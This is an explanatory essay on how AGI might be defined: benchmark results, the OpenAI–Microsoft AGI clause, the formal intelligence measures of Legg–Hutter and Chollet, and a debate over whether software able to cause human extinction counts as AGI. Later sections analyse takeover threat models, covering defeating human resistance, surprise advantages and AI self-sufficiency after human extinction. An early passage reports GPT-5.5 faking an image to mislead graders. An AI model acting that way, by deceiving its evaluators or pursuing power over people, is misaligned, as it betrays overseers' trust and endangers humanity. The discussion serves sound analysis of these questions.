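The November figures come from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, a difference of one project. The best model scored almost twice as high as the next, so a statement about what "AI" can do may be true of only one product. Some of the rise up to July may come from the software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety improved at the same time.

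In the autumn of 2025, when both tests were new, the best models scored nearly 48% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* attributes the gap partly to the instructions. GDPval describes each task in detail, while freelance clients often leave things out and expect the freelancer to work out what they want.

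The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from the human judges. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model, and a judge has to open the 3D model to notice. Long projects were no harder for the AI systems than short ones. They still couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. The time a project takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how much of "most work" AI still can't do.

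Even a score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would not show that a system met OpenAI's definition. As Welingelichte Kringen notes, the projects involve no manual work, no conversations with the client and nothing that lasts for months. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about both tests. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI can take over a whole profession. The Center for AI Safety says scores are doubling every three months and predicts that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. However, a score of 41.3% can double only once more, since the maximum is 100%.

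### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from that point. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI's description of its own structure, reported that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system.

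This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would. The Charter's definition was too vague to settle such a dispute. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder, the agreement also required the systems to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

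A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A limited product with many users could earn $100 billion, while competition could keep profits from a far more capable one close to zero. The reported wording also refers to the ability to generate profits, so someone would still have had to estimate what the systems could earn.

The companies have since rewritten the agreement twice. OpenAI announced the revisions on October 28, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and April 27, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

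| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Excludes AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Exclude AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
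| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Terms exclude AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, whatever the technical progress |

The 2025 revision made a declaration of AGI less damaging to Microsoft by letting the company keep its access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft would still have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive right to offer the models to other software developers through its cloud service. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said they were keeping the same contractual definition of AGI, which the statement did not disclose (OpenAI, 2026).

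Two months later the payments no longer depended on AGI. Willison concludes that the clause is dead, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. That is the natural reading, but OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) announced the same terms without mentioning AGI or explaining what had happened to the provision on research methods. The limits in the new terms are dates or sums of money, which can be applied without a panel of experts.

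Both chief executives had already played down the term. When the expert panel was new, The Decoder pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and OpenAI's chief scientist have since set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but they did not settle whether it would count as AGI.

### Unused abilities, physical work and changing jobs

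One objection to defining AGI by paid work is that a machine may be able to do a job long before anyone lets it. Hospitals need approval for new equipment, and firms take years to reorganise. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate capability from deployment, and both from the transformation of society. The objection works against definitions based on profits or growth, which an unused system cannot meet, but not against OpenAI's, since a system can be capable of outperforming people at work that nobody has given it. However, a system's abilities are harder to judge the further it is from real use, because a workplace trial exposes parts of the job that a test leaves out.

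If physical work counts, a machine that outperformed every scientist, lawyer and programmer might not be AGI because it could not do plumbing. That seems wrong as a judgement about intelligence, since paralysis does not make a physicist less intelligent. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute avoid this problem by counting only non-physical work, so AGI in their sense could arrive while a large part of the economy still depended on human physical labour. METR suggests that such a system might then lead to robots for nearly all physical tasks, especially if AI takes over the research, but the definition does not guarantee this.

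The hardest objection to answer is that work changes as machines take it over. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that clients were combining tasks in new ways. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The tasks that make up "most economically valuable work" therefore change from year to year.

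The test can become too easy if the list covers the work people did at some past date. Most people in 1800 worked on farms, and machines such as combine harvesters now do much of that work better than they did, but these machines are not AGI. If the list is instead whatever people earn money for today, the test may become almost impossible. Once a machine does a task well and cheaply, employers stop paying people for it, so the list always shrinks to the work that machines do badly.

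A list of occupations from a recent date, such as the year before the test, avoids both extremes, but it would not show whether the machine could take up an occupation that appeared the year after. People who lose one job can usually learn another. A system that could do every existing job but could not learn a new one would lack this ability, which employers value.

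## AGI as the ability to learn anything new

Some researchers think intelligence is the ability to learn new things. On their view, the skills a system already has are weak evidence of how intelligent it is. For example, a child who cannot yet read may have much more general intelligence than a program that beats everyone at chess, which may have none.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe intelligence as the ability to adapt to an unfamiliar problem as quickly as the problem allows. They contrast this with solving a hard problem immediately, which depends mostly on experience, and with solving it eventually, which may only require trying a vast number of answers.

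### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one. They wrote that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed this definition mathematically.

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. The agent does not know the rules in advance, so it can do well in many environments only by learning.

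The universal intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
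- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, and Σ means "the sum of".

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter consider this preference part of intelligence and want their measure to reward it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's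 razor. The principle also does not require the weight to halve with every bit.

The weighting can favour the less versatile of two agents. Suppose there are only two environments, A with a complexity of 2 and B with a complexity of 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A specialist that scores 0.9 in A and 0 in B gets 0.9/4 = 0.225. A versatile agent that scores 0.5 in both gets 0.5/4 + 0.5/32, or about 0.141.

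Specialists score lower when the test covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter point out that the chess machine Deep Blue would have a very low score, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that recorded the reward from each action and usually repeated the best one would score higher. But the score mostly reflects breadth across simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 or less.

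Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K, the length of the shortest description, for every possible environment. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They suggest that a practical test could replace K with a measure that also accounts for how long a program runs.

K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. An environment that takes 2 bits to describe on one machine may take 5 on another. The difference cannot exceed a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, but a few bits are enough to reverse a ranking. In the example above, a machine that swapped the complexities of A and B would put the versatile agent ahead:

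| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if K is 2 for A and 5 for B | Score if K is 5 for A and 2 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.028 |
| Versatile agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) later concluded, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that it makes universal intelligence "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with prediction, where a bad choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. A predictor sees the right answer after each mistake, but an agent may never try the action that would have shown it was wrong. Requiring a simple reference machine does not solve the problem, because measuring its simplicity requires another machine.

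### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Legg and Hutter measure intelligence only by success, and they accept that a gigantic table listing a good response to every situation would be highly intelligent. Chollet would disagree. He argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that when an engineer works out the answers to a test and writes them into a program, the intelligence is the engineer's, and the program is no more intelligent than a piece of paper with a proof written on it.

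Developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's phrase, by building in knowledge or adding training data. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into new skills. In simplified notation, his formula is:

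I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as having learned the task, and ω (omega) is how much reaching it is worth.
- C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers all such courses.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is high if a good solution has to differ a lot from the simplest one that fits the training examples, even with the help of what the system already knows.
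- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system has from the start.
- E is experience, the amount of relevant new information the system receives in training. A slow learner that needs the same information several times uses more of it.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. The training examples are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The short rule "positive numbers are true" fits both, but it fails if −0.1 is also true. A program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one is longer, but it labels −0.1 correctly.

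Suppose two systems reach the same skill level on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. Leaving aside ω, θ and p(C), a system that needs experience of 0.2 scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5, and one that needs experience of 1.0 scores 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. The first system is three times as intelligent on this measure because it learned the task from less experience.

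GD, P and E all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute this formula exactly either. Chollet offers it as a guide for research and does not claim it is the one true definition. In practice, he recommends comparing systems that have similar built-in knowledge and can learn the same tasks to the same level. He considers the one that needs less experience to reach that level more intelligent. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds, because he thinks people can meaningfully assess intelligence only on tasks relevant to humans.

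### How the ARC-AGI tests work

Chollet designed a test along these lines, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule, such as "complete the symmetrical pattern", turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three attempts to produce its partner exactly, including its size.

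The small number of examples limits experience. To keep priors roughly equal, the tasks use no words or learned symbols and rely only on core knowledge, the psychologists' term for assumptions people seem to be born with about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Every task is different, and a private set hidden from developers makes it harder to prepare answers in advance.

People solve these puzzles in an average of about 30 seconds, but for years machines did badly. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, systems that trained further on each puzzle's examples reached 53.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also made progress where models without such reasoning had not. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) says each new version of the test responded to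 weaknesses that progress on the previous one had exposed. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people took about 300 seconds per task.

Developers can still train models to do well on such tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a model could invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles would then hardly be new to it. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes something like this has happened, by accident or by design. While solving a task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor its colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training, but it does not show how much of its score came from that.

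ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win, through at least six levels that build on one another. The score depends on how many moves the player makes compared with people, so a system that tries everything until something works does badly. The foundation found that the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026, though one passed 60% in September.

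The foundation defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Even a perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 would not show that a system has this ability, because turn-based games on a grid are a small sample of human skills. The test also counts only moves, so a machine could consider millions of possibilities between moves without lowering its score, and would look more efficient than it was. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Such a test is useful for finding what machines still lack, but it is a poor basis for comparing their overall intelligence with people's.

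A correct answer to an ARC-AGI-1 task does not prove that a model can apply the rule to closely related cases, so *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether it can. The paper also notes that "skill acquisition" here means working out a rule from a few examples and does not require continual learning. A system with the amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5 could therefore get full marks without keeping what it had learned.

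Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, denies that intelligence requires learning. He considers a language model with permanently fixed internal settings intelligent in a field if it gives correct answers there, and he treats learning efficiency as a separate quality. This is reasonable for narrow competence but works less well for general intelligence, because no finite set of skills prepares a system for everything it may meet. The example is also less clear than it looks, since a model with fixed settings can often infer a new rule from examples in its instructions.

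### General intelligence as a kind of algorithm

Chollet judges a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns, whatever its design. Some people in the AI safety community think the design is decisive, because they believe general intelligence is a particular kind of algorithm that human brains run and other systems may only approximate.

They compare the difference to that between a mathematical function and a polynomial that approximates it. For example, x − x³/6 approximates sin x well when x is small. At x = 0.5, the two differ by less than 0.001, but at x = 5, sin x is about −0.96 and the polynomial is about −15.8. A language model might similarly match general intelligence in situations like those in its training data and go badly wrong elsewhere.

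People who hold this view draw several predictions from it. An approximation might need far more computing power than the real algorithm to get the same result. Its abilities could remain extremely uneven, genius-level on some problems and worse than a toddler's on others. It might be unable to enter new fields or come up with new ideas without a general intelligence to guide it. Its behaviour might stay coherent long enough to carry out very ambitious plans, perhaps even wiping out humanity, but become incoherent over much longer periods.

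They also predict how the length of the tasks that AI can complete will grow. METR measures this length by how long a skilled person would need. If models are acquiring real general intelligence, the length should grow faster than exponentially, because someone who can manage a one-year project has most of the skills for a two-year one. If models are only approximating general intelligence, growth may stay on the same exponential trend for as long as developers keep increasing computing power and data at the same rate.

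The evidence so far is ambiguous. In January 2026, METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time for recent models are closer to four months. This acceleration counts somewhat against the idea that models merely approximate intelligence, but a single change of pace could also come from better training methods or more investment. METR also considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

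The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current models reason well only in fields that their training covers and where they can get exact feedback on their answers, while human reasoning has no such limits. This exaggerates the contrast, because people also reason better about what they know. Models' rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are meant to be unfamiliar, is also some evidence against the claim, unless developers trained them on similar games.

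More basically, nobody has written down the algorithm. The best-known mathematical candidate is AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, but it is not computable, so humans, like machines, could only approximate it. If the algorithm is instead whatever the brain does, nobody knows enough about it to say which machines run it. There may also be no single algorithm, if Gopnik is right that different problems call for different abilities.

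Even if there is an algorithm for learning anything new, a system that only approximates it may be able to turn into one that runs it, or build one. Human judgement is noisy, but people who check their work can make a calculation as precise as they like. A system's ability to correct its own errors may therefore matter more than whether it runs the right algorithm today.

### Whether humans are general

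All this assumes that humans have general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) denies this. Its four authors, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people don't notice the abilities they lack. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better.

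Chollet also notes that people are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route between a few points on a map, which resembles ordinary navigation. But when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest methods, which is to always go to the farthest remaining point. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions and to some extent in three, but not in four. Chollet still calls human intelligence general in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider a contradiction in terms.

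Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither argument is entirely convincing. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop could also run any program, so this kind of generality does not distinguish people from ordinary machines. It also matters little that people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems, because most possible problems are patternless and nobody would ever want to solve them. People can learn carpentry, law and calculus with the same brain, and most users of the term AGI have this range in mind.

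Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" rather than AGI. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect specialised systems to do best, and argue that the AI that folds proteins should be a different one from the AI that folds laundry.

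Their proposal avoids the word "general", but it sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI because the system must be able to surpass people at every human task. It doesn't specify which tasks outside the human range are useful. Learning speed alone cannot show whether a system meets the definition, since a system that learned quickly but never got past beginner level would fail. Chollet avoids this problem by comparing learning speeds only at a fixed level of skill.

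Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all learning methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. If every pattern is equally likely, a learner cannot use what it has seen to predict what it hasn't. Majumdar uses the same result to reject the definition of AGI as a system that can learn any task. Legg and Hutter had already answered that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it gives some environments more weight than others. Chollet likewise notes that the problems people actually meet are far from a random selection. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is better than others at everything conceivable, but not one that can learn nearly everything people care about.

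Majumdar regards a system as general only relative to a stated set of tasks, and adds that a small change in the set can make the system no longer general. Suppose AGI requires success on 99% of tasks, and a system fails at only one kind, which makes up 1% of them. If this kind grows to 1.1%, the system no longer counts as AGI, even though it has not changed. Any definition with a sharp pass mark has borderline cases like this one. The problem is more serious if a system fails mostly at tasks that are rare in tests but common in use.

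The ARC Prize Foundation's definition partly specifies the tasks by limiting AGI to skills that humans can acquire. But nobody has listed these skills, or decided whether a machine that learned all but a few of them as fast as people do would count as AGI.

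## Whether a system able to end humanity must be AGI

Definitions based on mental abilities, paid work or learning all compare a machine with people. Some members of the AI safety community instead think that a machine with enough destructive power is AGI, whatever else is true of it. The LessWrong forum user niplav stated this view in the comments on Zvi's (2025) essay *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*.

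Zvi, who writes a newsletter about AI, was answering a White House official who had called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Zvi's own loose guess was that AGI would arrive in 2031. One commenter, Thane Ruthenis, agreed that AI was advancing fast but denied that it was advancing towards AGI. Ruthenis thought language models might automate much of AI research and so produce a model capable of eradicating humanity, but wrote that "that thing will still not be an AGI" because it would not run the algorithm of a general intelligence.

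niplav asked why anyone would define AGI by a system's internals rather than its capabilities, and then offered a criterion. In niplav's sense of the word, "any software that you can run on computers" counts as AGI if it "can cause the extinction of humanity even if humans try to prevent it".

niplav made clear that this is a sufficient condition and not a necessary one, and apparently even thought it about 30% likely that AGI had arrived some three years earlier, when no AI could have threatened humanity's existence.

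The exchange reflected a disagreement about whether general intelligence is one particular algorithm. People who think it is can ask whether a lethal program runs that algorithm. niplav doubts that such an algorithm exists, and suspects there are only many ways of thinking that vary along many dimensions, some of which people lump together as "generality". Someone who believes this has little reason to check how the program works before deciding whether to call it AGI.

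### What the criterion covers

The criterion applies only to software. niplav had earlier said that people on LessWrong talk about AGI because it could drastically change the future, and someone replied that a big enough antimatter bomb could do that too. Limiting the criterion to software excludes the bomb, which nobody would call AGI.

The word "can" means the criterion is about ability. A system could meet it and never hurt anyone, because it has no goal of doing so or because its owners keep it under control. So someone can accept the criterion and still think extinction very unlikely.

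The phrase "even if humans try to prevent it" matters most and is the least exact. It does not specify how many people try, how much warning they have or what equipment they can use. Suppose a program could overcome the defences of 2026 but not those of 2040, when people may have better medicines, more secure computers and more capable AI. The program would be just as general in 2040, but it could no longer kill everyone. Anyone who uses the criterion therefore has to decide how strong the resistance must be. If the defences are weak enough, a very simple program might overcome them.

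### The case for the criterion

niplav did not set out a full argument, but the best one probably goes like this:

1. People who knew that a system threatened to kill everyone would resist in many ways, and nobody could foresee all of them.
2. Software can overcome varied and unforeseen resistance only if it is competent in many fields and can handle problems that are new to it.
3. Software that is competent in many fields and can handle new problems is general, which makes it AGI.

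It follows that software able to cause human extinction against resistance is AGI.

The premise about resistance is the easiest to accept. Billions of people live under different governments and in different climates, and they have different skills. Some would try to switch the system off, while others would hide, look for cures or try to negotiate, and they would change their methods when these failed. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting competition about threats to humanity, who thought the most common argument there against extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. Large populations live in remote and harsh places, where they might survive even a nuclear or biological attack.

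Software trying to end humanity would face soldiers, doctors and engineers who each know their own field well, which supports the premise that it would need competence in many fields. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, says that to take over the world, a single AI agent would have to be better than the vast majority of other agents, human and artificial. The commenter thinks this extremely unlikely because specialists are so much better at their own work. The discussion also raises the possibility that an unspecialised AI could surpass even the most specialised humans. On either view, an AI that won would have to be good at a great many things.

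Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* distinguishes sharply between AGI and all other software. Ordinary software, however useful or dangerous, depends on people and would collapse if their culture collapsed. AGI could develop its own view of the world, make plans without human involvement and recognise adversaries. If only AGI could do these things, then any software that defeated determined opponents would have to be AGI. But the distinction is less sharp, since even a spam filter can adjust to people trying to get past it.

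Broad competence may not make a system general. Suppose human knowledge consists of 100 fields and overcoming all resistance takes mastery of 12. A system that mastered those 12 and was useless at the other 88 would be far more versatile than a chess program. But it would fall well short of Level 2 of Google DeepMind's grid, which requires competence at most cognitive tasks. It would also fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, which allows no gaps.

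After language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one commenter on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* took this as evidence that similar training could soon solve most technical problems. Another commenter warned that a system which does half the things in a domain may have mastered only one part of it and have no general competence in that domain. Likewise, a system that is good at everything it needs to defeat people might be generally competent, or it might have only those skills.

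The missing ability could be learning, for example. Vladimir_Nesov, another commenter on Zvi's essay, wrote in 2025 that language models were clearly not AGI because they could not keep learning from experience. Such a system would probably lose a struggle lasting years, because its opponents would keep learning, but the defect might never matter in a conflict lasting days. The system could then meet niplav's criterion and still fail any definition of AGI that requires long-term learning.

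### The asteroid, the virus and the bomb

A counterexample to the criterion must be software that can cause human extinction despite resistance but is not AGI. The table compares some candidates with an AI that plans and acts by itself.

| | Is it software? | Who supplies the plan? | Does it overcome resistance? | How many fields does it master? | Could it persist afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
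| Asteroid-steering program | Yes | The people who program it | Only if nobody can divert the asteroid in time | One | No |
| Engineered virus | No | Its makers | Possibly, if it spreads faster than people can respond | None | Only in other hosts |
| Enormous bomb | No | The people who set it off | Yes, if nobody stops them first | None | No |
| Narrow AI tool directed by a person | Yes | The person | Only with the person's help | One or a few | No |
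| AI that plans and acts alone | Yes | The AI | It has to, if people notice in time | Probably many | Only if it is self-sufficient |

A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion imagined rocket flight-control software programmed to find a large asteroid and steer it into the Earth. This software could cause human extinction, but it is plainly not AGI, because it does only one thing.

The comment does not address resistance. People who saw the asteroid coming would presumably try to divert it. If they succeeded, the program would not meet the criterion. If they had no suitable rocket or too little time, the program would cause extinction despite their efforts, and so would literally meet the criterion. But they would have failed because of the asteroid's mass and speed, not because the program outwitted them.

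A defender of the criterion could reply that the software itself must respond to the resistance. But a program that corrected the asteroid's course whenever people pushed it aside would do this in one narrow way. The defender could then require the software to cope with many kinds of resistance, including kinds its programmers never thought of. This probably rules out every steering program, but only by writing generality into the criterion, which makes it trivially true that any software that meets it is general.

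An even simpler program raises the same problem. Suppose somebody built a device that could kill everyone, put it where nobody could reach it and connected it to a timer. The timer's software could be a few lines long, and it would cause extinction whatever people did. The destructive power comes entirely from the device, so the criterion needs a restriction, such as requiring the software to start with ordinary access to the world and no ready-made weapon. niplav would probably accept this. Even so, changing what a program is connected to can greatly change what it can do to people without changing how general it is.

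The virus and the bomb are not software, so they do not refute the criterion as niplav worded it, but they count against the idea behind it, that defeating people takes broad competence. A virus can defeat doctors without any medical knowledge if they notice it too late or have no treatment for it. It would not need to understand the opposition, however varied that opposition was.

Ruthenis gave two software examples. One is an enormous flowchart that lists what a general intelligence would do after every possible sequence of observations. The other is Cyc, a project to build AGI by having experts enter human knowledge piece by piece, which took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to collect 30 million statements. Ruthenis thought Cyc could probably defeat humanity if it were the size of Jupiter. No computer of that size exists, but a definition has to cover conceivable cases too.

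These examples persuade only people who already think that AGI must run the right algorithm. The flowchart would be highly intelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure. Ruthenis also quoted a passage by the writer Gwern about an AI that merely "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", which ends "(The deaths, however, are real.)" Ruthenis took it as a description of what extinction by something other than AGI would look like. niplav read it as mocking people who would insist during such a disaster that the AI was not really AGI.

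Ruthenis accepted that policy should be largely the same whether or not the lethal system is a real general intelligence, but wanted to keep the distinction because it affects predictions. If language models only approximate general intelligence, the approximation may become dangerous only at a size that nobody can afford. Ruthenis expected this to be the case, judging by the models of 2025, and gave a combined probability of about 20% to the scenarios in which language models transform or destroy the world.

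### Surprise and decisive advantages

Software that acted before anyone recognised the threat would meet little of the varied opposition that the argument for the criterion relies on.

Whether such software meets the criterion depends on how strictly one reads the words about resistance. On a lenient reading, people need only try to stop the software when they find out, even if they are too late. A program with a narrow range of skills might meet this version by taking people by surprise. On a strict reading, the software must be able to succeed against people who had warning and time to prepare, so the same program would fail if they could stop it.

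A system can still have an advantage after its opponents have been warned. A chess grandmaster can prepare for months to play a modern chess program and try any strategy. The game will reach positions new to both the program and its programmers, and the program will still win, using no skill except chess. A system therefore does not always need broad abilities to overcome varied and unforeseen resistance.

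Chess players have to obey the rules, but in a real conflict the grandmaster could unplug the computer, and the chess program could not stop this. So software needs broad abilities when its opponents can shift the conflict to an area where it is weak. It may not need them if it has an advantage that prevents this shift, such as acting so much faster than people that the conflict is over before they can change their approach.

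Nobody knows whether any single advantage would work against all of humanity. The more people differ in where and how they live, the less likely one method is to reach them all. This makes the argument for the criterion plausible as a prediction. If software started without a ready-made weapon or a human planner and could still kill everyone despite their preparations, it would probably be good at a wide range of things. But this is a claim about the world that could be false, and the meaning of "AGI" does not guarantee it.

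### When a person supplies the plan

A narrow AI tool used by a person is the most realistic counterexample, because less dangerous versions already exist. This case also raises the question of what it means for software to cause something.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI becomes an existential danger when it combines three properties. It is better than the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve its objectives, and it understands what it would gain by acquiring power over people. Carlsmith deliberately avoids the term AGI and allows that a dangerous system might not excel in every field.

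A person could supply the planning and the understanding of power. A government agency, for example, might have software that is superb at carrying out tasks but never sets its own goals. Officials would choose its objectives, decide when it should act or hide, and protect it from interference. Together, the officials and the software could do things that neither could do alone. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, was a far less powerful weapon of this kind. It depended on years of human planning and detailed intelligence, and it had no aims of its own.

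The officials and the software together form a system that has all three of Carlsmith's properties, but its generality comes from the officials. A mathematician with a pocket calculator is also a generally intelligent system, and nobody concludes that the calculator is AGI. If the criterion covered software that could cause extinction with unlimited human help, much ordinary software might qualify.

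It is more sensible to require that the software could end humanity alone. The directed tool then does not meet the criterion, so it is not a counterexample. However, the line between directing software and merely starting it is blurred. A person might work out every step and have the software only execute them, or type a single sentence and leave everything else, including the planning, to the software. One way to judge the cases in between is to ask whether someone with no relevant expertise would have got the same result. If so, the competence was in the software.

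Catastrophe without a planning AI might also come sooner, since a system needs only some of the dangerous properties if people provide the others. Treating everything short of AGI as safe would then be a mistake. Reliance on people does limit the danger, because one person can direct only so many systems, and the communication between people and software gives others a chance to notice. Anyone who wants to rule the world also wants to stay alive, so this kind of misuse might permanently deprive nearly everyone of power without causing extinction in the strict sense.

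### Killing everyone and outlasting them

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that killing all humans is much easier than doing so "in such a way that you can persist and grow indefinitely without them". To survive afterwards, an AI would have to keep its hardware running indefinitely, and at present AI depends on people for everything physical. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would stop, chips would wear out and nobody would make new ones.

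In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra has proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and industry, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human "suddenly dropped dead". The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had earlier proposed defining AGI by a similar condition.

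According to Cotra, the AIs would have to use robots to maintain their power supply and the buildings that house their chips, or they would shut down. They might at first make more copies of themselves by writing more efficient code, but such improvements would run out. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build new data centres and power stations. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, and cope with heat and pollution from their factories and with rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Eventually they would need science and technology well beyond what people have now.

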